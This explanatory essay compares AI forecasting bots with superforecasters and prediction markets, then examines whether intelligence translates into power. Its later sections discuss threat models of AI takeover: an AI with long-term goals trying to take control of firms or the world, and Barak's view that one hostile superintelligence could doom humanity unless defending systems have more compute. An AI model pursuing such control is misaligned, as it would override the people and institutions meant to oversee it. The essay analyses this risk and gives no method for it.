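The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing forecasting test with 500 questions per round. Software generates half of them from statistical series such as share prices, and the other half come from forecasting sites and prediction markets. In a typical prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents implies a chance of about 36%. The human competitors are superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Thirty-nine of them made one set of forecasts in July 2024, and ForecastBench uses their median forecast for each question.

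In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several language models. Its p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first identified entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which often concern one-off events, so forecasters can rely less on looking up past frequencies.

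A high p-value is only weak evidence that two forecasters are equal, because a real difference can go undetected in a small sample. By August 2026, only 57 of the market questions the superforecasters answered had resolved. The institute also warned that the AI systems were answering newer questions than the people had, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

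Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, made that weakness its main objection in *Not So Fast*. It argues that AI systems that keep improving are being compared with a two-year-old snapshot of people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and experiments have found that teams beat individuals. The company also thinks many of the market questions are too easy to answer from a database. One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, whereas the company's clients ask about unfamiliar risks.

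These are fair objections from a company with an obvious interest in the result. But the comparison also favours people in one respect. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that the median of a crowd is usually more accurate than any one member, so it is hard for a single model to beat. That matters less for Cassi's system, which combines several models.

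The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. Metaculus, a forecasting website, already compares bots with up-to-date human forecasts. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes how ten of the site's professional forecasters, chosen for their records there, answered 99 questions in early 2026. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus used other questions to choose the ten best bots, then combined their forecasts into a team forecast.

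For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is 100 times the natural logarithm of $b/h$, where $b$ and $h$ are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave that outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, for example 49% instead of 60%.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
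|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The lead of 0.26 is negligible next to the variation between questions (p = 0.935). Good Judgment had praised Metaculus for keeping its human forecasts up to date and noted that the professionals were winning "by a large margin", which is no longer true. In February, Metaculus (2026) extended the trend and expected AI to overtake its professionals by mid-2027. That projection was for ordinary models with a standard prompt, however, and the specialised bots had almost caught up by the spring.

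People still did better individually in the summer, when professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of the ten best.

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament that lasts about four months. In the spring of 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. In July, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that a bot would win the summer Cup at 15%. On 5 September, according to Hindustan Times, bots finished first, second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat bots from four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million.

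The Cup is a noisy test, because each season has only about fifty questions. Halfway through the summer, just two of the people and two of the bots from the spring's top ten were in the top ten again. The Cup also doesn't attract all the best human forecasters, and many entrants skip questions. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, 1,130 people took part in the spring, but only 54 competitors forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. The blog Telling the Future (2026), whose author works with Preseen, calls such results closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head competition.

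The same author had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on political questions, but he has since changed his mind. He used to think that forecasting required judgement from lived experience. He now suspects that people often use judgement because proper analysis would take too long. A language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, and Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. If he is right, speed matters much more in forecasting than Narayanan and Kapoor supposed, and some of the bots' success comes from having more information, since a human who had read the same documents might have reached the same forecast.

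### Matching people and beating the price

A forecaster who copies the market price will usually score well without adding any new information. In a contest, this gives no advantage because rivals can see the price too. Matching the accuracy of superforecasters therefore does not necessarily mean improving on public information.

ForecastBench includes the market price in the prompt for its market questions, so readers can check how much the entrants add to it. The pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) checked this in *The Copier Line* in August 2026, using 423,396 forecasts, and published the code. Of the 527 entries with enough settled questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was demonstrably more accurate.

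The test was slightly harder than a comparison with the price entrants were shown, which is how Dominus describes it. ForecastBench scores each forecast against the price on the day the forecast was due, ten days after the price in the prompt, so an entrant who copied the older price would tend to finish a little behind. On a more lenient comparison, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored no higher than they would have by copying the older price.

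The finding that none beat the market depends on a correction for the number of tests. Among 527 tests, a few will look impressive by chance. Dominus calculates that if none of the 90 entries that weren't clearly worse than the market had a real advantage, about two would still appear to beat it. Two did, and neither passed the correction. But these were Cassi's system and the superforecasters, the two entries people were arguing about before Dominus ran the analysis. Taken alone, their p-values were 0.004 and 0.017, which is reasonable evidence that both have a real advantage over the market. On their 57 questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market.

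Ordinary language models depend heavily on the market price. ForecastBench converts a Brier score $B$ into an index, $100(1-\sqrt{B})$, so answering 50% every time earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100. On market questions, its own test models earned about 51.5 points without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have earned 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw, although Dominus warns that a resemblance doesn't prove copying.

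The published index can also mislead when its scale changes. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that the superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, the superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi's system had 76.6. The superforecasters hadn't made any new forecasts. Their score fell because the benchmark's questions had become harder for the market, and Dominus found that this had changed the scale.

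Other comparisons with market prices gave similar results. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) measures how much a leading language model's forecast adds for someone who already knows the price. Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, the forecasts added close to nothing, and larger models did no better. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round for which their forecasts are public. The Scientist's *AI and Humans Duel to Predict World Cup Outcomes* (2026) describes a Trinity College Dublin study that scored people and AI agents against the betting odds during the 2026 football World Cup. Partway through the tournament, the AI agents were 158 points below the odds on average, and the people were 725 below.

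Good Judgment also cites a test by the Financial Times, in which an AI system matched the market on decisions by the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. The system's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters beat the market before the Fed's meeting in September 2025, when they gave an interest-rate cut a 100% chance and the market gave it a chance in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, and their Brier score was better than the market's by less than 0.01. If the Fed hadn't cut, they would have scored 1, the worst score possible.

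The day before the American elections of November 2026, superforecasters were again slightly ahead. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for them on 16 races, compared with 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket, assuming that the Democrat won an undecided race in Alaska. About two-fifths of that gap comes from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and the market price implied 43%. The 16 results are also far from independent, because a national swing moves them together. The result is consistent with a small human advantage over the market but adds little evidence for one.

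### From $35 to $1.9 million

According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the American prediction market Kalshi. Hindustan Times puts the final sum at $1.94 million and calls it the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. His success is surprising if hardly any AI system can beat the market price.

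That ranking is a reason for caution. People hear about the traders who make millions and seldom about those who lose their first $35, so the stories they hear are a biased sample, a problem statisticians call survivorship bias. The trader's money grew about 55,000-fold. In a fair game, a gambler's average fortune never changes, so nobody without an edge can have a better than 1 in 55,000 chance of making that much. If a million people each took that gamble with $35, about 18 would succeed by luck.

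Millions of Americans use prediction markets, but few bet everything again and again, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. Preseen's bots also provided separate evidence of skill by coming second and fifth of 173 in Metaculus's spring bot tournament and third in the spring Cup. The edge was probably real, but the profit exaggerates it, because a skilled trader with ordinary luck would have attracted less attention. The start-up FutureSearch has reported a more typical result, a gain of about 6% between June and September on a portfolio of $100,000.

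Profits like these are compatible with the ForecastBench results. ForecastBench scores entrants on every question, including the half where the market price is within five percentage points of 0% or 100% and there is almost nothing left to gain. A trader can ignore those questions and bet only when a price looks wrong.

AI systems also benefit from speed. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that many people can beat prediction markets, but they may need hours to find a mispriced question and hours more to analyse it, and can then stake only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI system can do this on hundreds of markets a week. Alexander asked the trader whether another seven months would multiply the money by the same factor again. The trader said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money and similar systems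 were now competing for the rest. Preseen's other founder expects AI systems to dominate these markets soon.

### Is there room above the best forecasters?

In an essay published in July 2026, Alexander called Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction a great test case. He thought that if AI reached the level of the best human forecasters and then stopped improving, people might be near the limit in other skills too. If it kept improving, we should worry that it would surpass people in those skills as well.

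Daniel Reeves replied in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that he expects AI to become only slightly better than the best human forecasters, because he thinks most events worth predicting are about as chaotic as next month's weather. His evidence is *Prediction Without Markets*, a 2010 paper he wrote with Goel and others, which compared prediction markets with polls and very simple statistical models on American football, baseball and film revenues. The markets' errors were only 3% smaller than those of the simple models for sport and 6% smaller for films.

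Reeves also rejected forecasting as a good test of superintelligence. He expects AI to become far better than people at most things, but not at forecasting. He compared using forecasting to judge the dangers of AI to concluding that superintelligence is harmless because it can't beat people at Candy Land, a children's game with no decisions. He added in a footnote that a true superintelligence might prove him wrong about forecasting.

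In August, Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, arguing that the percentages look small partly because of the simple models used for comparison. For sport, the simple model used both teams' records and which team was playing at home. The market reduced the error further, by half as much as adding the teams' records had. Sports leagues also try to keep results uncertain by using salary caps and drafts to spread talent evenly. For films, the simple model already included how many screens would show each film and how many people had searched for it online.

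The 2010 paper had already addressed part of this objection by repeating the football analysis using only games between a winning team and a losing one. The crudest model did worse on these games, with an error of 15.1, but the error was 13.5 for the simple model with team records and 13.0 for the best market. So the market's lead over the simple model stayed small when the games were less even. Alexander wasn't convinced, because geopolitical questions seem much more predictable than sport. Good forecasters improve on guessing 50% by about 0.04 in Brier score for sport and about 0.13 on Metaculus.

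That comparison shows that Metaculus questions are easier, but not how much forecasts could still improve. An improvement of 0.13 leaves a Brier score of about 0.12, and nobody knows how much of that error is irreducible. The 2010 study doesn't settle this either, because it compared simple models with markets, while the dispute is about how far the best forecasters are from the best possible forecasts. Reeves can still point out that polls, markets and simple models all end up with nearly the same error, which suggests that they are close to the limit unless they all lack the same information.

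Earlier results from human forecasters give some reason to doubt that forecasting is near its limit. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as well as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Someone who had studied only the regular forecasters might have mistaken 60 days for a limit on how far ahead politics can be predicted that well.

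Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people. To estimate how far, he uses a scale based on Metaculus results, on which the average person scores 0, professional forecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He gets three estimates by analogy. AI will stop at about 56 if it improves on people by as much as markets improved on simple models. It will reach about 65 if its lead matches that of Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, over ordinary superforecasters. It will reach about 85 if its lead matches that of chess programs, which can now give up more than two pawns and still match the best people. Alexander admits that the conversions are rough and that he relied on AI for some of the arithmetic, so the scores are best read as illustrations of what different amounts of room for improvement would mean.

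Alexander also translates the scores into probabilities. Suppose a market run by excellent forecasters gives an event a 50% chance, and the event is going to happen. The three hypothetical AI systems would on average give it 54%, 56% and 62%. He finds this exciting but says it may sound disappointing.

This should disappoint a gambler less. If the market prices a batch of questions at 50%, a well-calibrated AI system might assign 64% to half of them and 36% to the rest. Because the system is well calibrated, the events happen at those rates, and its average forecast for the events that happen is $0.64^2 + 0.36^2 \approx 0.54$. That matches the lowest of Alexander's figures, but the system still picks the right side of the bet 64% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of skill. The third column gives the reduction in root mean squared error, the square root of the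 Brier score, which is the kind of measure Reeves and his co-authors used.

| How often the system picks the right side | Average forecast for events that happen | Reduction in error compared with the market | Average gain per dollar bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50.5% | 0.5% | 10 cents |
| 60% | 52% | 2% | 20 cents |
| 64% | 54% | 4% | 28 cents |
| 70% | 58% | 8% | 40 cents |
| 75% | 62.5% | 13% | 50 cents |

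On questions like these, reducing error by 3% to 6% corresponds to picking the right side about 62% to 67% of the time. Reeves's studies measured other things, such as film revenues, so this is only an illustration. But it shows how he can call an improvement razor-thin when a trader would consider it a large edge. Squaring the errors makes a modest advantage look tiny, because an advantage of ten percentage points over a coin toss reduces the Brier score by only $0.1^2 = 0.01$.

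A trader who picks the right side 64% of the time and follows Kelly's rule doubles their money in about 17 even-money bets. At that rate, turning $35 into $1.94 million would take around 275 bets, which a busy AI system could find in a few weeks. But the rule would require stakes of over $500,000 towards the end, far more than most mispriced questions can absorb. The number and size of the bets that other people were willing to accept would therefore limit the trader's profits well before the unpredictability of the world did.

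By December 2026, the evidence had not settled Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The best bots and the best people are about equal on questions that resolve within a few months. Bots gained almost 19 points on the Metaculus professionals between mid-2025 and spring 2026, then one more point by the summer, a change too small to distinguish from chance. This slowdown could be the start of a plateau or a one-season pause in a series that has risen and fallen before. If the bots pull clearly ahead, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong in a field they chose themselves. Even if the bots level off, Reeves's argument still applies, and people might be near the limit in forecasting but far from it in chemistry or engineering.

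### Conditional, causal and long-range questions

An agent that wants to change the world needs to know what will happen if it acts one way instead of another, and forecasting tournaments rarely test this.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs, such as the chance of a stock-market crash if the Democrats win the next election. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported that the Forecasting Research Institute had found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the condition. Researchers at the institute expect gradual improvement. They believe that AI still trails the best superforecasters on these questions, but they wouldn't guess whether it is better than an average smart person.

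Even a perfect conditional forecast can lead to bad decisions. Suppose recessions make people more likely to vote for Democrats. A Democratic victory would then predict a weak economy the following year even if the party's policies did no harm, because the recession that caused the victory might still be going on. A voter wants a causal forecast, which compares the same economy under each party.

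A forecaster can get closer to a causal answer by adding more conditions, such as whether the economy was already weak and whether the country was at war. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. No team of people would forecast all of them, but an AI system could for a modest fee. At least one company tries something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method also depends on including the right conditions. If forecasters omit a factor that affects both the election and the economy, all the forecasts will share the same error.

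Causal forecasts are hard to check because nobody can rerun an election year with the other party in power. The institute's researchers plan to address this problem with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which players build cities, develop technology and fight wars. They can save a game, replay it many times from the same point and count how often each outcome occurs. They can then change one thing in the saved game and repeat the process. This would reveal the true conditional and causal probabilities, so they could score an AI system's forecasts directly.

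A good score in Freeciv wouldn't show that the system understands real economies, which are far more complicated and have no rulebook. The researchers are more interested in the differences between scores. If AI systems are much less accurate on causal questions than on ordinary ones inside the game, they may show a similar drop outside it. This is plausible but untested, and cause and effect might be unusually tidy in a game written by programmers.

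Human and AI superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it solved one. A single surprise like this doesn't prove poor forecasting, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Several errors in the same direction are stronger evidence of it, although they may all come from a single mistake about how fast AI was improving. Good forecasters usually start from how often something happened in the past and adjust slightly, which works badly when a trend has no close precedent.

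Long-range forecasts are the hardest to test because researchers would have to wait decades for the answers. One study has examined forecasts over 25 years, but only those made by people. An ideal test would ask an AI system that knew nothing about recent decades to predict them. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* gives a reason to expect long political forecasts to remain less accurate than weather forecasts. Governments watch one another and change their plans, whereas the weather isn't affected by how people respond to a forecast. A published forecast of an invasion may lead the target to strengthen its defences, which may prevent the invasion.

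In the meantime, people have to decide how far to trust forecasts that nobody can check yet. Alexander asked two commercial AI forecasters whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They put the probability at 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three might share the same mistake. He also asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, which his own movement is spending heavily to achieve. The two systems gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. He remained hopeful about the treaty, partly because he believes AI specialists have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have.

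## Human ability, success and power

Heads of government and chief executives have to make the kind of long-range judgement that forecasting tournaments rarely test. Swedish military records show that they are more intelligent than most people but far from exceptional, which suggests that intelligence is not the main route to power. Some critics of the takeoff argument conclude that a far more intelligent AI would make a superb engineer but not a much better ruler than a human.

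### The engineer and the chief executive

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), accept that AI may one day far surpass people in many fields. They divide work by how soon anyone can judge it. An expert can assess a bridge design or a scientific paper as soon as it is finished, but nobody can be confident about a company's ten-year strategy until the company has carried it out. Over longer periods, chance events and other people's reactions accumulate until even the best analyst predicts no better than a simple rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman therefore expect an AI engineer to dominate an unaided human engineer, but an AI chief executive to have little or no advantage over a human one.

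Their other main point is that an AI that tried to take control would be competing with people who had their own AI systems for writing software, designing proteins and guarding networks. Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. Both firms benefit from AI engineering, so the second can gain an advantage only through better strategy, where they think extra intelligence helps least. They argue that an AI could take over only if systems with long-term goals were much more useful than systems without them.

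They add a reason related to training. A system that learns by trial and error may get a reward only at the end of a task. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 200 gets through 50 steps, so the system rarely gets a reward to learn from. Unlike a chess program, which can return to an earlier position and try another move, a company can't go back and retry an earlier decision.

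Chess also gives a reason to doubt that human-machine teams will stay competitive. Barak and Edelman note that such teams consistently beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but that no major tournament for them seems to have been held since AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner no longer adds anything. One reader also questioned the division between jobs, noting that the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, whereas many chief executives worry mainly about the next quarter.

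### The Swedish scores

For decades, nearly all Swedish men took a test of logical, spatial, verbal and technical ability before military service. According to *The Long-Term Cognitive and Socioeconomic Consequences of Birth Intervals*, the army converted the results to a nine-point scale with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Barak and Edelman take their evidence from a study by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, who matched these scores to the men's later occupations.

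| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings in kronor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568,000 |
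| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |

The heads of large firms earned three times as much as doctors but scored lower. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. That group would average 9 on this scale, but the heads of large firms averaged 6.7, a higher score than about 80% of men get.

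Among chief executives, however, the scores show the opposite pattern, with average ability rising with the size of the firm. Barak and Edelman define a long-term goal partly by how many people it involves. The head of a firm with 250 employees deals with more people than the head of a firm with 15, and probably plans further ahead.

### Why the most successful are rarely the most able

The average score of successful people is a poor guide to how much ability helped them. To see why, suppose that success $S$ depends on ability $A$ and on everything else, $E$, which includes luck, health, ambition and family connections. Measure all three in standard deviations from the average, and assume that they follow normal distributions and that $A$ and $E$ are independent. If the correlation between ability and success is $r$, then

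$$S = rA + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,E$$

With $r = 0.3$, each extra standard deviation of ability raises a person's expected success by 0.3 standard deviations. The gain is the same at every level of ability, so this model has no diminishing returns.

Now consider the most successful 0.1% of people. They are all at least 3.09 standard deviations above average in success, and their mean is 3.37. In this model, the average ability of people with success $s$ is $rs$, so the average ability of this group is

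$$0.3 \times 3.37 \approx 1.01$$

That is 7.0 on the Swedish scale. A correlation of 0.25 would give 6.7, the average for heads of large firms. The most successful people are only moderately able on average because great ability is rare and most of the variation in success comes from other things. People who are fairly clever and extremely fortunate in other ways are much more common than people who are extremely clever.

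The same model gives a different impression if we start from ability and ask how likely success is.

| Ability | Chance of reaching the top 0.1% in success |
|---|---|
| Average | 1 in 1,700 |
| 1 standard deviation above | 1 in 580 |
| 2 standard deviations above | 1 in 220 |
| 3 standard deviations above | 1 in 92 |

A person three standard deviations above average in ability is about 18 times as likely as an average person to reach the top. Yet only about 1.5% of those at the top are in the top 0.1% for ability. The Swedish averages are therefore compatible with steady returns to ability, but many other relationships could produce the same averages.

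Career choices distort the comparison between occupations further. Suppose that very able people are twice as likely as others to win an election if they stand, but only half as likely to stand. They would then be no more common in parliament than in the population, even though ability doubled a candidate's chances. In *The effect of early cognitive ability on earnings over the life-cycle*, Falch and Sandgren (2008) compared ability at age ten with earnings from age 20 to 65, and found that most of the benefit of early ability came through choices about education. Clever children tend to stay in education, which leads many of them into professions such as medicine and law. Medical schools also select students largely by their grades, whereas voters don't choose politicians that way.

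Barak and Edelman anticipate part of this objection. They doubt that companies would pay chief executives so much and still overlook cleverer candidates who would do the job better. But companies may have few such candidates to choose from. If a job required someone in the top 0.1% for intelligence and the top 1% for each of two unrelated qualities, such as charm and stamina, only one person in ten million would qualify, about one person in Sweden. A board may therefore value intelligence highly and still accept less of it to get enough of the other qualities.

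### Does ability level off among top earners?

In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) found apparent support for Barak and Edelman's conclusion. They studied 59,387 Swedish men who had taken the army's test at 18 or 19, and averaged each man's wages over 11 years centred on the age of 40. Average cognitive ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners, fewer than 600 men, scored slightly lower than those just below them. Ability also levelled off in the most prestigious occupations, though less clearly.

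An article about the study from the University of Amsterdam (2023) suggests that luck and social background probably matter a great deal at the top. Luck could explain the plateau if its effects are sometimes enormous. Someone who joins the right company just before it grows a hundredfold may earn more than anyone could through ability alone, and such people would then make up much of the top 1%. The straight-line model above leaves out such extreme luck, so it can't produce a plateau.

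Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö found no plateau in neighbouring Finland and Norway, using records of more than 350,000 men in each country. According to their abstract, reproduced in *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than men in the middle, who scored about half a standard deviation higher than the bottom 1%. Ability rose most steeply near the top. Some high scorers earned very little, but hardly any top earners had very low scores.

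Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, an early draft of the Finnish half of this work, found that 29% of the top 1% of earners had the highest of the nine possible scores. The middle half of scores covered about 1.5 standard deviations among men with below-average earnings, but only 0.9 among the top earners. A separate test of qualities such as self-confidence and leadership motivation gave curves of almost the same shape, so the top earners were unusual in more than intelligence.

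The Finnish curve is weaker evidence of increasing returns than it looks, because a steady relationship appears steeper at the top when plotted against percentiles. Moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile of a normal distribution takes only a quarter of a standard deviation, but moving from the 89th to the 99th takes more than one. Terviö found that men at the 90th percentile of earnings were on average at about the 68th percentile for ability, and the top 1% were at about the 80th. The straight-line model with a correlation of 0.375 gives the 64th and 77th percentiles, nearly the same gap. So the Finnish results are roughly what steady returns would produce, whereas the Swedish plateau needs a special explanation.

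Terviö calls the difference between the countries a mystery. He suggests that Swedish top earners may have taken more of their income as capital gains, which wage records miss, or that more of them made little effort on the test. The blog post *IQ & Income* suggests that high ability pays off late in a career, and notes that the Swedish plateau is less clear among men who had worked for 20 years. A late payoff doesn't explain the main difference, because the Swedish and Finnish studies both measured earnings between the ages of about 35 and 45.

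Pay may also be a poor measure of success. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018) found that wages in Swedish finance rose sharply relative to other industries, but found no sign that finance workers had become more talented, either on average or at the top. Some of the highest wages therefore seem to depend more on the industry people work in than on their ability.

Studies that compare the earnings of men grouped by ability are more informative about the returns to ability. The review *Monetary Valuation of Children’s Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* describes one such study of Swedish recruits, in which earnings rose fastest with ability among the lowest scorers and at similar rates in all the other groups. Terviö mentions a much larger effect in Finnish research on inventors. About 7% of men with the highest score on a spatial reasoning test later filed patents, compared with less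 than 1% of those who scored below the median.

### Can someone be too clever?

Army tests don't distinguish well among the most able people, because everyone above a certain level gets the same top score. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, avoided this problem by giving 12- and 13-year-olds a university entrance test designed for much older students. In 2014, David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell reported on 1,650 participants who had been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at 13. About four decades later, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, and the group as a whole held 681 patents.

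Those rates are far higher than in the general population, for executives as well as for scientists. Earlier follow-ups also found that participants in the highest quarter of the top 1% earned more doctorates and patents than those in the lowest quarter, so the benefits of ability continued above the 99th percentile. But nearly 98% of the participants did not become top executives of major companies, and many probably never wanted to. The study also can't fully separate the effects of ability from those of the family support and special teaching that often came with it.

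In 2021, Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris looked for a point at which higher ability stops helping or starts to hurt. They compared test scores in youth with later education, work, health and social life for 48,558 participants in four long-running American and British studies. Most outcomes either improved steadily with ability or hardly depended on it. They found no threshold above which ability stopped helping, and no outcome that high ability reliably made worse.

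A smaller 2017 study by John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Keith Simonton does suggest that very high intelligence can be a disadvantage for leaders. They tested 379 managers and asked colleagues to rate the managers' leadership. Ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120, then fell. The cleverest managers may have been harder to understand or had less in common with their staff. The ratings measure the impression managers make, not their results, but leaders who depend on other people's cooperation need to make a good impression.

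### The narrow range of human minds

All these studies compare people with other people, and a weak link between ability and success within a narrow range is compatible with an overwhelming advantage outside it. In chess, a player rated 20 points above an opponent scores about 53% on average, so someone who studied only such games might conclude that chess is mostly luck. Under the same rating formula, Stockfish's lead of about 700 points over Magnus Carlsen gives it an expected score of 98%.

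The model with a correlation of 0.3 between ability and success doesn't establish that greater intelligence brings a decisive advantage. In that model, someone ten standard deviations above average in ability would have a 46% chance of reaching the top 0.1% in success. But intelligence tests rank people against one another, and nobody has ever scored that far above average, so we can't say what such a person could do. The model assumes a straight-line relationship between ability and success, which might steepen or flatten long before ten standard deviations.

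People also share constraints that have little to do with intelligence. Each person has one body, sleeps for about a third of the day, can attend one meeting at a time and has only a few decades to build a career. A brilliant politician has to win trust one relationship at a time, much as a mediocre one does. These constraints reduce the rewards for intelligence in every study of humans. An AI system running as many copies would have different constraints, so it could gain more or less from intelligence than a person does.

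### Culture and individual intellect

People who expect AI to dominate often compare humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are stronger than people but survive only where people let them, and the usual explanation is that people are more intelligent. But Barak and Edelman think the ability to pass on knowledge matters more than the gap in intelligence between one human and one chimpanzee. Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and could build on more work, and they see no reason to think he was cleverer. Modern people can split atoms, though their brains are much like those of hunter-gatherers.

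In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 two-year-old children and 106 chimpanzees. The two groups did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause, but the children did much better at learning a solution by watching someone else. This suggests that children become skilled at learning from others before they gain any large advantage over chimpanzees in solving physical problems. It doesn't show that adults reason no better than chimpanzees, because two-year-olds are still developing.

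A human alone in an unfamiliar place often does badly. The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior in 1861, in country where Aboriginal people lived well. The two men ate nardoo, a local fern, without preparing it as the local people did, and grew weaker on a diet that should have helped keep them alive. The local people had inherited a way of preparing it that the explorers, however intelligent, failed to work out in time.

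Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, applies a similar argument to politics. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, he writes, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. The definition avoids this conclusion if it accounts for a person's resources, because Stalin commanded a state and most of his rivals didn't. Patel mainly argues that rulers get such resources through authority and trust, which lead large numbers of people to cooperate with them.

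Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who developed the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain had many inventors like him, and their work helped it build an empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that IQ predicts the prosperity of nations much better than the incomes of individuals. That comparison is hard to interpret because rich countries have better schools and health care, which raise test scores. Patel expects firms run by AI to outcompete others through ordinary commerce, without any one AI outthinking everybody.

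However, culture and intellect are hard to separate. Chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn to read or build engines, because culture accumulates only in brains that can absorb it. The comparison with animals therefore supports a narrower conclusion than either side usually draws, which is that individual intelligence made human dominance possible, but one isolated human would never have achieved it. An AI trained on human writing isn't isolated in the way Burke and Wills were, since it begins with much of what people have recorded. It would still lack unwritten knowledge and the authority that Patel describes.

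### Barak's later position

Barak now works on OpenAI's alignment team as well as at Harvard. His later essays rely much less on the claim that intelligence is of little use in long-term strategy, though they don't retract the 2022 argument. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he writes that if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity, "we'd be doomed". He hopes there will be many. He gives the example of North Korea, whose weapons might have let it rule the world two hundred years ago but which is now a poor and isolated state. He thinks the outcome depends on how powerful a hostile AI is compared with the systems defending against it. As a first approximation, he measures this by computing power, and he argues that people can keep the present balance if defenders have a large enough advantage in it over attackers.

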